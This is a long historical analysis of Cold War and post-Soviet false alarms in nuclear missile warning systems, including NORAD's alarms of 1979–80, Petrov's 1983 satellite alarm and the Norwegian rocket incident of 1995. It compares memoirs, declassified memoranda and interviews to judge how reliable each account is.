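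A year later Hart and Goldwater told the public without qualification that the radar had picked up a rocket body close to re-entry. In a caption to its 2022 release, the National Security Archive also described the object as coming from space. Investigators may have found better evidence after Odom wrote, which would make the doubts out of date. Or the most likely explanation may have come to be treated as fact as it passed from one office to another. The two notes from October 1979 don't show which happened, but they are a good reason to treat one-line causes in official lists with some caution.

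The Senate report mentioned no aircraft movements during the March 1980 alarm over Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands. But Odom recorded that SAC's readiness changed at 9.30 p.m. and that the NEACP, the president's airborne command post, began to roll at 9.32, as the conference opened. This alarm apparently stayed out of the newspapers, which weakens the idea that visible movements made alarms public, though a single aircraft taxiing at night is much less conspicuous than ten fighters taking off.

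The same memorandum shows how easily someone could count an alarm twice. Odom dated the call to the evening of 14 March, Washington time, while Hart and Goldwater dated it to 15 March, presumably because the military used Greenwich time. Odom also wrote of two missiles, whereas the senators wrote of four. The State Department's Office of the Historian (2024) published the memorandum in a volume released in March 2024, 44 years after the alarm.

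### Older alarms

The evidence for the years before 1978 is much more scattered. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a Top Secret history, gives an official account, written about 15 years later, of the Greenland radar's echoes from the moon in October 1960. The Pentagon commissioned the history, which covers events up to 1972, as one of eight studies of the arms competition with the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive, which posted excerpts in 2012, officers quickly understood that the warning was false.

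Several more false warnings, some involving NORAD, occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a false warning was especially dangerous. Sagan described them in his 1993 book, *The Limits of Safety*. The Archive says they had been virtually unknown for many years. In 2012 it wrote that it "remains to be learned" whether there were significant incidents in the years after the crisis.

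Another possible false alarm came to light in 2016. On 23 May 1967 a group of sunspots produced a series of flares and some of the strongest bursts of solar radio noise ever recorded. In *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues estimated the probable effect on the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, whose radars operated at 440 megahertz. No observatory was measuring the sun at that frequency, but one in Massachusetts had recorded an enormous burst at 606 megahertz, and the researchers considered it "virtually certain" that the noise at 440 was extremely high too. The far north had nearly 24 hours of daylight, and some of the radars pointed directly at the low sun.

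An officer who did not know about the flares could have mistaken this interference for Soviet jamming before an attack. The American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* reports that the storm disrupted the radars at all three sites. According to Earth Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war*, at least a few bomber crews ran to their planes, and some seem to have reached the runway. The Air Force had recently set up a solar forecasting centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, and its staff told NORAD about the storm as it happened.

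The scientific evidence for this account is much stronger than the military evidence. Observatories published their measurements within a few years, and these consistently show that the storm was exceptional. To describe the military response, Knipp and colleagues relied heavily on participants' recollections and on Air Force weather documents from the early 1980s. One of those documents refers to a "near incident" and to agencies that made "uninformed decisions", but it does not identify the agencies or the decisions. The researchers observed that the document "delicately sidesteps the circumstances". Their suggestion that the storm could have had catastrophic consequences is plausible, but nobody has published orders or logs from the bomber bases that would support it.

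The version of the weather documents that the researchers quoted was never classified. It was open for more than 30 years, but few people outside military weather forecasting would have thought to look there for a nuclear incident. Whether the episode counts as a false alarm is also debatable, because the storm blinded the radars and did not make them report incoming missiles, even if some officers concluded that an attack was under way.

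### The phone call to Brzezinski

The best-known story from this period, about a phone call to Brzezinski, does not match the documents well. Robert Gates published it in a 1996 memoir and credited it to Brzezinski. In Gates's version, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The alarm had come from exercise tapes that someone had put into the computer.

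The tapes point to the alarm of 9 November 1979, and the call came to be dated to that day. The Archive used that date in its 2012 collection, as did *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012), a post on the Unredacted blog announcing the collection.

Most of the other details fit 3 June 1980 better. The threat assessment conference that night began in the small hours, roughly as in Gates's account. Budura's talking paper, which evidently uses Greenwich time, puts the start at about 1.50 a.m. in Washington, while Podvig's reconstruction puts it an hour later. According to Brown's memorandum, SAC's screens first showed 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020, while the NMCC's display went from 200 to 220. In November, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The match with June is not exact, and the November display did include more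 than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the jump from a few hundred missiles to more than two thousand looks much more like June.

Either Brzezinski or Gates probably combined the two alarms. The October 1979 alarm may also have influenced the story. Odom was on the phone at four that morning, thinking about the last few minutes before impact, and told Brzezinski so the same day.

Odom may also not have made the calls at all. A note in the Archive's 2020 release records his reaction to the conference of 3 June: "I monitored the call last night – eerie". This would be odd to tell Brzezinski if Odom had woken him three times that night. The rules did not require Brzezinski to be on the line either, because the conference stayed at the threat assessment level and never became a NUCFLASH call.

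The timing in Gates's version is also a problem. He has the news that other sensors had reported nothing arriving at the last possible moment. Brown, however, told Carter that the lack of any sensor reports had made duty officers aware "from the beginning" that the June warnings were probably false. Odom was listening to those officers and would presumably have heard this. But Brown wanted to reassure Carter and may have made the officers sound calmer than they were.

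Odom could still have phoned Brzezinski without being required to, and a private conversation might have left no written record. The November papers do not mention a call, but that is weak evidence against one, since Odom was writing there about how to answer Brezhnev. If the call happened, it was probably in June 1980. The version with three calls and one minute to spare has no support in the documents.

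The Archive suggested in 2012 that officials hid the call from reporters in November 1979, but they could not have done so if there was no call that month. Either way, in a note on Brown's report, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Carter called the alarm "a serious mistake" that "should have been reported to me immediately".

### What the files leave out

Documents written at the time are usually better evidence than memories recorded 16 years later, but officials also write them to make a case. Brown's explanation of the November alarm is one of the main papers historians now rely on. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called it "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which it was impossible to work out what had happened. Odom thought it added very little, and recommended giving it to Carter "if only for the record".

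Cuts can remove the most important part of a document even after a long review. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written after the second June alarm, Odom proposed four steps to Brzezinski. The published text gives three of them. In the second step, Odom argued against some kind of option, but the words identifying it are missing, and the step's line in the closing summary is blank. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* thanks reviewers from the Defense, Energy, State, Justice and Homeland Security departments, among others, and an appeals panel that ruled on disputed documents. These cuts remained in 2024, after those reviews.

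Detailed accounts of how each SAC base responded to the 1967 storm do not exist, according to Earth Magazine, and it is unclear whether they were destroyed or never written. The difference matters for estimating the undercount, because if staff routinely destroyed such logs, records of many other alarms could also have been lost.

Other unpublished records probably exist. Hartinger wrote in a letter of March 1980 that a review board had investigated the November alarm under a standing regulation, much as a board would investigate an aircraft accident. The letter was released without the board's report. If the regulation applied to other failures of the warning system, there may be reports on alarms that nobody outside the military has heard of.

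Officials also decided against making some records. In June 1980 Odom wanted an outside commission, because SAC and the Joint Chiefs could not "be left to review the problems alone", but within weeks he had changed his position. Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, proposed a White House study of the chances of accidental nuclear war. Odom argued in a memorandum of 17 July, *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (1980), that the Pentagon had already done its own study. He wrote that another would reduce public confidence and could lead to debates about weaknesses in the command system, "debates we cannot win". Odom was pleased to have kept the matter "in the Pentagon where it belongs". A White House study might have established how many alarms there had been, and its papers would now be in the Carter Library, where historians have looked.

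That library has shaped the known record more than any other collection. The Office of the Historian's *Sources* calls it the best source for high-level decisions on national security between 1977 and 1980. Its folder on missile warning incidents begins in November 1979, so a researcher who opened only that folder would miss the alarms of June 1978 and October 1979. The State Department's editors, who were choosing papers for a history of policy, included false alarms in their volume because the alarms had increased Carter's concern about the command system. They had no reason to list every one.

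Almost all the new evidence for 1978 to 1980 comes from the White House or the Secretary of Defense's office, with a few NORAD papers from Sagan. Much of it comes from Odom, who was on the NMCC's call list and regularly wrote short notes to Brzezinski afterwards. The apparent cluster of alarms in those years therefore partly reflects who kept records and whose files researchers have opened. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. Such alarms would have stayed out of the newspapers, and the Carter Library's files end in January 1981.

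## Memoirs and interviews: the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

No Soviet log, memorandum or inquiry report about the false alarm of 26 September 1983 seems to be public. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from people who wrote or talked about it ten or more years later, above all Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty that night.

The alarm began shortly after midnight at Serpukhov-15, the control station for the Soviet warning satellites. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, retells it from a book by the American journalist David Hoffman. A siren sounded and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" because the computer had reported an American missile launch. It then reported more missiles, five in all, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the operators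 watching the satellite's picture directly could not see a launch. Petrov told the next command post that he considered the alarm false.

### From a military journal to the Washington Post

General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence troops from 1967 to 1986, disclosed the alarm in 1993. His recollections, "Unknown Troops of a Vanished Superpower", appeared that year in four issues of Russia's *Military-Historical Journal*. Podvig cites those issues for the official inquiry into the alarm, so they already covered the episode. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) also dates Votintsev's disclosure to the early 1990s. Popular accounts often date it about five years too late, to a memoir he published in 1998.

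A newspaper article from the same year, 1993, may have been just as important. Dmitry Likhanov's "How It Was on the Night of 25 to 26 September 1983" appeared in *Sovershenno Sekretno* ("Top Secret"). General Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded the satellite unit in 1983, pointed to the article when he wrote that the alarm was secret at the time and that the media began to discuss it only in the early 1990s. His account is in Pozdeev (2019), *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"), a book marking the centenary of Votintsev's birth, which reprints Votintsev's writings alongside the memories of Sobinov and other colleagues.

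Sobinov thought Votintsev's memoir might have prompted the article, but it is unclear which came out first. Either way, Likhanov probably had another source, because the headline gives the exact night, whereas Votintsev's text, at least as the centenary book prints it, gives only "July 1983". On present evidence, the alarm became public about ten years after it happened, though an earlier mention could still turn up in the Russian press.

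The story took roughly six more years to reach a wide audience in the West. Hoffman interviewed Petrov for the Washington Post in 1999, and most later versions draw on that interview. It is the source of Petrov's remark about having "a funny feeling in my gut". *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) used Petrov's account as the starting point for a technical analysis of the alarm.

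Petrov gave further interviews, including one to the Moscow News in 2004 and another to Hoffman in January 2006. Hoffman then told the story at length in *The Dead Hand* (2009). On his Russian Nuclear Forces Project website, Podvig calls this the best description of the incident and discloses that he helped Hoffman with some of the book's materials. A 2014 documentary described Petrov as "the man who saved the world". Petrov died in 2017, but his death did not become widely known for about four months.

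Between 1993 and 1999, the alarm was public, but mainly to readers of Russian military history or Russian newspapers. Other Soviet alarms could be in the same position now, described in a veteran's article that nobody who compiles lists of false alarms has read.

### Why nothing leaked in 1983

American crews sometimes ran to their bombers during false alarms, which may have helped make the alarms public. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union did not keep nuclear-armed bombers on alert, either on the ground or in the air, and there is no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the September warning. The most drastic step it could have taken, with the political leadership's approval, was to issue a "preliminary command", which would have allowed the communications system to carry a launch order but would have been hard for a passer-by to notice.

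Anyone who wanted to reveal the alarm would also have had trouble finding an outlet. The state censored the press, and no Soviet legislator could visit command posts and publish what he learned, as Hart and Goldwater could.

Everyone involved in the inquiry had good reason to be discreet. General Yevgeny Gavrilin, then a colonel in the Defence Ministry directorate that ordered warning equipment, described the inquiry's work in the centenary book. Votintsev led the group that met near Serpukhov. According to Gavrilin, the commanders tried to prove that the designers and the ordering directorate were at fault, not the duty crews, while the chief designer's representative tried to blame the crews. Gavrilin argued with Votintsev for three days and nights before the group agreed on a text and signed it.

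Votintsev recalled that the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, accepted the inquiry's findings without asking questions and punished no one. In February 1984, less than five months after the alarm, Votintsev received the title Hero of Socialist Labour for services to the country's defences.

RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reports that Petrov's superiors first praised him and promised a reward, which never came. They later reprimanded him over paperwork and moved him to another post, and he retired early. According to Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, the reprimand was for errors in the logbook. In 2004 Petrov told an interviewer that if he had received official recognition, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the system's faults. Forden and colleagues reported that he also believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat.

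Sobinov remembered the aftermath as much gentler. In his version, Votintsev came to the command post, listened to a report and criticised nobody, and later said that Petrov had acted competently. Gavrilin's account helps reconcile Sobinov's memory with Petrov's. In it, one side of the inquiry wanted to blame the crew, as Petrov suspected, but Votintsev's side defended them. Whoever was behind the reprimand, an officer who had just received one had little reason to talk about a secret system.

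Petrov's questioners pressed him on why he had not written down the details in the logbook immediately, so any archived control-room record of that night may be poor. Gavrilin observed that investigators of a fault in orbit have almost nothing to work with and are lucky if some of the satellite's telemetry survives. Still, the group signed a report, so a record of the alarm did exist, though it was secret. If the participants had kept quiet, outsiders would probably still not know about the alarm.

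### Where the witnesses agree

None of the three generals was in the control room when the siren sounded. Sobinov arrived after Petrov had reported the alarm as false, Votintsev came later, and Gavrilin took part only in the inquiry. The vivid details, such as the red letters and Petrov's reasoning, therefore come almost entirely from Petrov.

| Witness | Role in 1983 | Date given | What the system reported | How far the warning went | Head of the inquiry |
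|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Duty officer at Serpukhov-15 | 26 September | Five missiles | Automatically to the General Staff | Not mentioned |
| Votintsev | Commander of the missile and space defence troops | July | A mass launch | Petrov stopped it at the satellite station | Varennikov, of the General Staff |
| Sobinov | Commander of the satellite unit | Night of 25–26 September | Launches of single missiles | To the early-warning system's command post | Not mentioned |
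| Gavrilin | Colonel in the ordering directorate | None | An attack warning of the highest category | It stayed inside the warning system | Shabanov, a deputy defence minister |

The central facts do not depend on Petrov's own testimony. Votintsev and Sobinov both named him as the duty officer who recognised the warning as false, and all three generals described a formal inquiry. Their accounts were not wholly independent, since Sobinov certainly knew the published story by the time he wrote. But Sobinov disliked the attention it had received and called the Western awards for Petrov "political speculation" designed to play up a Russian military threat, so he had no wish to support a legend about him.

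The centenary book calls for some caution because it is a tribute. Its compiler had been the early-warning army's chief political officer, and it opens with a greeting from the commander of Russia's Space Forces. But this bias probably makes its account of the false alarm more credible, because a compiler paying tribute had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. The book is also about the closest thing to an official acknowledgement of the alarm. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* noted that the Russian government had neither confirmed nor denied the incident.

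The witnesses disagree most about how far the warning travelled. In the popular version, Petrov kept it from his superiors. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* calls this a breach of instructions, and Forden also writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Petrov refused to pass the alert on. Votintsev, too, credited Petrov with stopping it. Sobinov, however, wrote that the station sent the warning to the early-warning system's command post and that Petrov, following his instructions, then reported it as false. According to Hoffman's 1999 article, the alert went automatically to the General Staff. Podvig also thinks it went automatically through the entire chain, and that Petrov's assessment followed.

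Sobinov and Podvig are probably right that the computer sent its own warning up the chain of command. Petrov told the BBC's Russian Service in 2013 that nobody would have objected "if I had sent my report up the chain of command", which seems to contradict them. But he may have meant a report confirming the attack, which he could have withheld even if the computer had already sent its warning. If the warning went all the way up, officers at several command posts knew about it, and apparently none of them made it public for ten years.

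The accounts agree more closely on the cause. Votintsev blamed software that could not yet cope with heightened solar activity. Gavrilin argued that the fault occurred when the satellite's field of view crossed the line between day and night, much as a driver is briefly blinded on leaving a tunnel. The Washington Post reported that investigators had traced the alarm to sunlight reflected off clouds. Forden and colleagues reached a similar conclusion through their own analysis, but they called the cloud explanation a "guess". All of these explanations involve unusual light that the computer misread, but the role of clouds is less certain than most retellings suggest.

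### July or September?

A semi-official Russian history, *Frontiers of Defence, in Space and on Earth* (2003), confirms that there was a serious false alarm in 1983 but places it in July. Podvig suggested on his website that this date might be an error. The centenary book points to a possible source, Votintsev's recollections, which came out ten years before the history and also give July. N. G. Zavaliy, whom Podvig cites as the history's author, had been chief of staff of the early-warning army under Votintsev. He most likely took the date from Votintsev, in which case the history is not independent evidence for July.

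Votintsev did not remember dates very well. In the centenary book, the last commander of the missile and space defence troops says that Votintsev kept no diary. A couple of pages before the passage on the false alarm, Votintsev describes reporting to Ustinov about the explosion of the American space shuttle in January 1986, but Ustinov had died in December 1984.

There is much better evidence for September. Petrov and Sobinov gave that date, as did Likhanov's 1993 headline. The satellite's orbit provides a check that does not depend on anyone's memory. Forden and colleagues drew a line from Cosmos 1382, the satellite watching the American missile fields that night, to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Extended into space, the line met the sun at the moment the alarm went off. The sun, the satellite and the missile fields line up this way only around the equinox, when high clouds could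 have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. If Petrov had been wrong about the date, the line would probably have missed the sun, though the alignment does not prove that clouds caused the alarm.

There may, however, have been a second alarm in July. Gavrilin gave no date and remembered that the system's chief designer, Anatoly Savin, was on holiday during the inquiry. But Sobinov said Savin came to the station for a meeting, and Votintsev named him as one of the inquiry's deputy heads. Gavrilin also named a different chairman. According to Podvig's summary of the 2003 history, the alarm led to a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the chief designer, but Votintsev remembered no reproaches.

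These could all be ordinary slips of memory about a single event, or the witnesses may have combined two alarms, as probably happened with the phone call to Brzezinski. A single alarm in September is more likely, because the only evidence for one in July comes from Votintsev and a history that probably followed him. Gavrilin's account is the best reason to keep the question open.

### Other Soviet alarms

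According to Podvig, Soviet false alarms "happened all the time". He cites the 2003 history for the claim that warnings reached the General Staff's central command post "with some regularity". The army's former chief of staff was in a good position to know this. More recently, Podvig told Korducki that false alarms were relatively common and that the Soviet military had established procedures for checking them.

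Podvig does not give a number, and it isn't clear how many of these alarms involved more than a quick check. But the claim that they were frequent is plausible for technical reasons. Votintsev wrote that the satellites detected thousands of aircraft taking off on afterburner every day, and that engineers did not yet fully understand how solar flares would affect the sensors. When the system entered full service in 1982, its performance was, by his account, unsatisfactory.

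The 2022 post on Podvig's website briefly mentions that the Soviet Union apparently had its own "training tape" accident in the 1970s. Podvig probably described the same episode more fully in 2025. On 13 January 1978, a senior Communist Party official was visiting a warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To demonstrate the system, the unit's commander switched the main computer to training mode without warning higher headquarters. The exercise simulated Chinese missiles heading for the Soviet Union, and every higher command post, including the General Staff's, received the alarm. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed.

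The Soviet alarm closely resembled NORAD's of November 1979, which came almost two years later. In both cases, simulated data got into a live warning system. The Soviet system had a related failure in March 1979, when it processed an American missile trajectory used for calibration as if it were real. NORAD's staff could presumably have learned from both Soviet failures, but the Soviet military had no intention of disclosing them.

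Podvig also describes a mistaken order from the mid-1970s. A technical fault sent an automatic instruction to go on combat alert to about thirty command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Only one division obeyed, and the rest recognised the mistake. This was not a false alarm in the usual sense, because no sensor or computer had indicated incoming missiles. The account comes from a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer. The two training and calibration errors come from another Russian history published the same year.

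All of these episodes have something memorable in them, such as an important visitor, an obvious blunder or an officer who ignored an order. The 1983 alarm led to a commission that reported to the defence minister, and an officer involved later became known as a hero. A retired officer would have had very little to write about a warning that a crew checked and dismissed in two minutes, even if there were dozens like it. Podvig may therefore be right to be confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, even if many minor ones are not.

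### A disputed launch order on Okinawa

Testimony given decades later can also put doubtful events on the record. In October 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Aaron Tovish's article *The Okinawa Missiles of October*, about an alleged American launch order during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It relied mainly on John Bordne, who had served with an Air Force missile unit on Okinawa, then under American control. Bordne said that crews there received a coded order to launch their nuclear-armed cruise missiles, and that a captain, William Bassett, held off until headquarters cancelled the order. Other veterans of the missile force on Okinawa said that no such order had come.

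The claim partly resembles the account of September 1983. In both, an officer notices an inconsistency and refuses to treat an apparently valid message as real, and the public learned about it long afterwards from someone who had been there. No published official record supports either account. Critics could have made much the same objections to Petrov's story in 1999 if he had been its only source.

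Petrov's account is better corroborated than Bordne's account of Okinawa. Petrov's commanding officer and the general in charge of the whole force both confirmed that Petrov had identified a false alarm, and the satellite's orbit fits the date. Bassett had died before the article about Okinawa appeared, so he could not confirm Bordne's account, and men who had served in the same force contradicted it. Their denials are not conclusive, since crews at one launch site might not have known what happened at another. But an order to launch nuclear missiles should have left traces in several headquarters, and no published document confirms it.

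The Okinawa story should not be listed as an established incident unless such a document appears. Even then, it would not be a false alarm, because Bordne described a mistaken order to fire rather than a mistaken warning of attack.

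## An announcement by the president: the Norwegian rocket of 1995

The false alarm of 25 January 1995 became public the same day, faster than any of the other three well-known alarms. A Russian military source gave a news agency a badly wrong account of it that afternoon. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal that connects the Russian president with the military command. Officials added very little afterwards. Ten years later, *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (Podvig, 2005) stated that the details had "never been officially disclosed".

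### The notice from Norway

Norwegian and American scientists launched the rocket, a Black Brant XII, from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It had four stages, weighed about six tons and was the largest rocket the range had launched. According to *How Boris saved the Kremlin* (Higgins, 1995), it took off at 06.24 GMT, or 9.24 a.m. in Moscow. It flew north, away from Russia, and came down in the sea off Spitsbergen 23 minutes later.

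Norway had announced the launch. On 21 December 1994 its Foreign Ministry sent a note to the embassies in Oslo, saying that three research rockets would go up between 15 January and 10 February. They could be launched between 5 a.m. and noon on any day when the scientific conditions were right. The note listed the areas where each stage would probably fall and asked the embassies to inform their governments. It said that no reply was necessary, so the ministry would not have known whether the information had reached any radar operators.

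The Los Angeles Times' *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995) dates the notice to 14 December, citing a Norwegian defence spokesman. The spokesman may have meant a different notice, since Norway issued more than one. Higgins reported that Norway also posted a warning on the international aviation network and, on the day of the launch, broadcast the time and place on shipping frequencies.

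The Russian warning crews evidently did not expect the rocket, but it is unclear where the notice of its launch stopped. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*, a news item from January 1999, blames the Russian bureaucracy for losing the notice. The military may instead have received it and treated it as routine, since the range had already launched more than 600 rockets. The notice named the Black Brant XII without explaining that it was much bigger than its predecessors. The main clues to its size were its four stages and the predicted landing point of the last one, about 1,800 kilometres north of the range.

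A Russian government spokesman, Valery Grishin, confirmed on the day of the launch that Norway had fully informed Moscow. The Moscow Times' *False Report Of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm* reports that Grishin described a weather-research rocket, a description that matches the two small rockets in the note better than it matches the Black Brant. This is slight evidence that somebody had read the note and misunderstood it, though a reporter's paraphrase could also explain the wording.

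### A leak with the wrong story

News of the alarm seems to have stayed inside the Russian government until 4.15 p.m., more than six hours after the rocket had landed. According to the Los Angeles Times, an unnamed military source then called Interfax, a Russian news agency, and said that Russian forces had intercepted a "combat missile" from northern Europe that had violated Russian airspace. Interfax considered the source well placed and reliable, and published the story.

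Almost all of it was wrong. The rocket was not a weapon, it had stayed at least 185 miles from the Russian border, and nobody had fired at it. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command, told the newspaper that the claim of a shoot-down was "totally preposterous" because Russia had no working system that could intercept such a missile.

About 50 minutes later Interfax quoted a different source, in the air defence command, who said that a missile had come from Norway but that its path had quickly shown it would land outside Russia. Interfax also reported that three Russian early-warning systems had picked up the launch. This correction was the first roughly accurate account of the alarm, although Interfax kept citing sources who insisted that the rocket was military. None of the officials quoted that day mentioned the president or a briefcase.

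The Norwegians learned about the alarm from the commotion that followed. A bank telephoned the rocket range to ask whether it had caused a sudden rise in the dollar, and the range's director had to leave a meeting to assure callers that nobody had attacked Moscow.

Blair thought the original call could have been a scare tactic, the product of rumours about the radar report, or the work of a crank. A crank is the least likely of these, because Interfax knew its source and there really had been a rocket. Rumour would explain the mixture of true and false details well, but the source's motive remains unknown.

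### Yeltsin's statement

By Thursday 26 January the story was fading. Russia's new ambassador in Oslo had called the incident "nothing but a misunderstanding", and diplomats were inclined to agree. Then Yeltsin, leaving on a one-day trip to Lipetsk, spoke to Vyacheslav Terekhov of Interfax, who had to explain the agency's mistake the day before.

The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* quoted Yeltsin as saying, "I indeed yesterday used for the first time my 'black' suitcase with the button". He said he had instantly contacted the defence minister and the generals he needed, and that "we tracked the path of this rocket from beginning to end". When Terekhov asked what the launch had been for, Yeltsin replied that "somebody perhaps decided to test us" because the media kept saying the Russian army was weak.

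The newspaper said it was unclear whether this suitcase was also the one that could release nuclear weapons. Later writers have nearly always assumed that it was. The Nuclear Museum, for example, identifies it as the *cheget*, the Russian name for the nuclear briefcase, and calls this the only known time a Russian leader activated it.

Parts of the statement are hard to believe. Yeltsin said the Norwegians had not expected Russia to spot the rocket because it "was not so big", but it was the largest they had launched. He also said the military had known within a minute where it would come down. If that were true, he would have had little reason to hold an emergency consultation. He also could not have followed the flight from the beginning, because the radars had to detect the rocket and the warning had to pass through several command posts before it reached him.

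### A real alert or a political display?

Yeltsin's announcement may have been a candid, if boastful, account of a real alert. Or he may have exaggerated or invented his part in it for political effect, while the Russian army was fighting a badly planned war in Chechnya.

There is good evidence that the warning system did react. The rocket's flight resembled one possible opening to an American attack. According to Forden, radar technicians thought it looked like a Trident missile from a submarine, on a path that would allow a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to blind Russia's radars. Blair pointed out that a missile fired from the waters off Norway could reach Moscow in less than 15 minutes, so the Russians were especially nervous about that direction. *Strategic Command and Control*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the radar operators telling a general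 on duty that they had detected an unidentified missile with an unknown destination.

Several specialists also accept that the alert reached Yeltsin. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the computers had classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the system had automatically activated every level up to the briefcase. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), a collection of Russian and Western accounts, quotes this passage. In Frontline's interview *alexander pikayev*, Alexander Pikayev, who surveyed the early-warning system in 1997, said that the information had gone to the national command authorities and that Yeltsin had been able to use the briefcase.

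Sokov questioned how dangerous the episode was. He wrote that officers assessed the situation within minutes, that the alert status then returned to normal, and that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews. Pikayev likewise thought the episode showed that the system worked. R. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert", but he had left the agency about two weeks before the launch, so his account was probably second-hand. It is also unclear how many of those who later described the briefcase had evidence other than Yeltsin's own words.

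One reason to suspect that the announcement was a political display is that it was useful to the Russian government. General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, made almost the same boast as Yeltsin. He said that three separate tracking stations had followed the rocket, and that foreign observers who had been saying, because of Chechnya, that Russia's forces were in decline should take note. On 27 January the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* argued that Moscow needed a propaganda counter-offensive and that the rocket had been useful for this. According to Higgins, some Western military observers in Moscow thought Yeltsin might have made up the whole story about the suitcase.

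Moscow's diplomatic response also did not fit the suggestion that someone had tested its defences. Foreign diplomats noticed that Yeltsin did not mention a protest to Norway. After two meetings at the Russian Foreign Ministry, the two governments called the matter a misunderstanding and declared it closed.

Some parts of the military had a narrower interest in the alarm. In 1997 *Izvestia* reported that officers at the warning station had quickly seen that the rocket posed no danger. Its sources said there was a proposal at the time to put missile defence under the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces. The alarm gave the people who would have lost their independence a chance to show Yeltsin how important they were. This would explain why officers might have promoted the alarm to him, whether or not it had reached him on the day.

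Podvig is more sceptical than Sokov. In a 2020 interview with Russia Matters, he called it "highly unlikely" that the alarm had reached Yeltsin, though he thought it had probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army. He found it "quite plausible" that someone had staged a briefcase scene for Yeltsin the following day. He based this on his understanding of the system and on conversations with unnamed people who knew how it worked.

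Almost everyone agrees that radars detected the rocket and that officers took it seriously for a few minutes, so the incident should be in any list of false alarms. Accounts differ on the president's role. Podvig's view that it was staged seems somewhat more likely than Yeltsin's version, given the errors in the statement and the obvious motives, but no published logs settle the matter. Sokov could also be right that the briefcase switched on automatically, in which case Yeltsin may have exaggerated what he did with it.

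Because officials gave few details, later writers have been free to speculate. In 1999 Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called the alarm "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". In 2013 Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, wrote that "we believe" Yeltsin's senior officers had advised him that he had to launch. Among the Russian accounts that Russia Matters collected, only a 2018 newspaper article comes close to supporting this, and it says merely that Yeltsin had the option of retaliating.

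### Why an announcement says little about other alarms

A leader who chooses to announce a false alarm presumably expects to gain from it. The 1995 alarm suited Yeltsin because a foreign rocket had caused it, so no Russian equipment or officer was to blame, and because he could present the outcome as proof that the radars worked. The 1983 satellite alarm had neither advantage, and it stayed secret for about ten years. As late as 2014, *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Russian military's newspaper, wrote that the 1995 episode had restored trust in the armed forces.

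The number of such announcements therefore depends mostly on how often an alarm is useful to a leader, so Yeltsin's silence about other alarms is not evidence that there were none. The war in Chechnya was a temporary reason to speak. If the rocket had been launched a year earlier, before the war, he might have had no interest in mentioning it.

The words "for the first time" give a little evidence of how often alarms occurred. Yeltsin had controlled the briefcase since the end of 1991, so if he was telling the truth, no earlier alarm in those three years had led him to use it. But alarms that officers settled at lower levels could still have been common.

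The Russian military made another flattering disclosure in January 1999, after Norway launched a similar research rocket. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the chief spokesman of the Strategic Missile Force announced on the day of the launch that Russian sensors had detected the rocket and confirmed that it was no threat.

### What governments had agreed to tell each other

Norway's note was an ordinary diplomatic courtesy. The United States and the Soviet Union had made more formal arrangements to keep each other from misreading a launch or an accident, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's part in them. These arrangements could in principle give each government a record of the other's false alarms, but they cover very few, least of all those that start inside the warning system.

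| Arrangement | What a state must report | Purely internal false alarms | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement on accident measures | Unidentified objects on warning systems, or signs of interference, if they could create a risk of nuclear war | Probably not covered | Probably in force, with no expiry date |
| 1976 protocol | Apparently the same events, by urgent message | Probably not covered | Unclear, but tied to the 1971 agreement |
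| 1988 launch-notification agreement | Planned launches of long-range land-based and submarine missiles | Not covered | Probably in force, with no expiry date |
| Joint data exchange centre, agreed 1998–2000 | Launches that warning systems detect | Covered only if a sensor reports a launch | Never opened |

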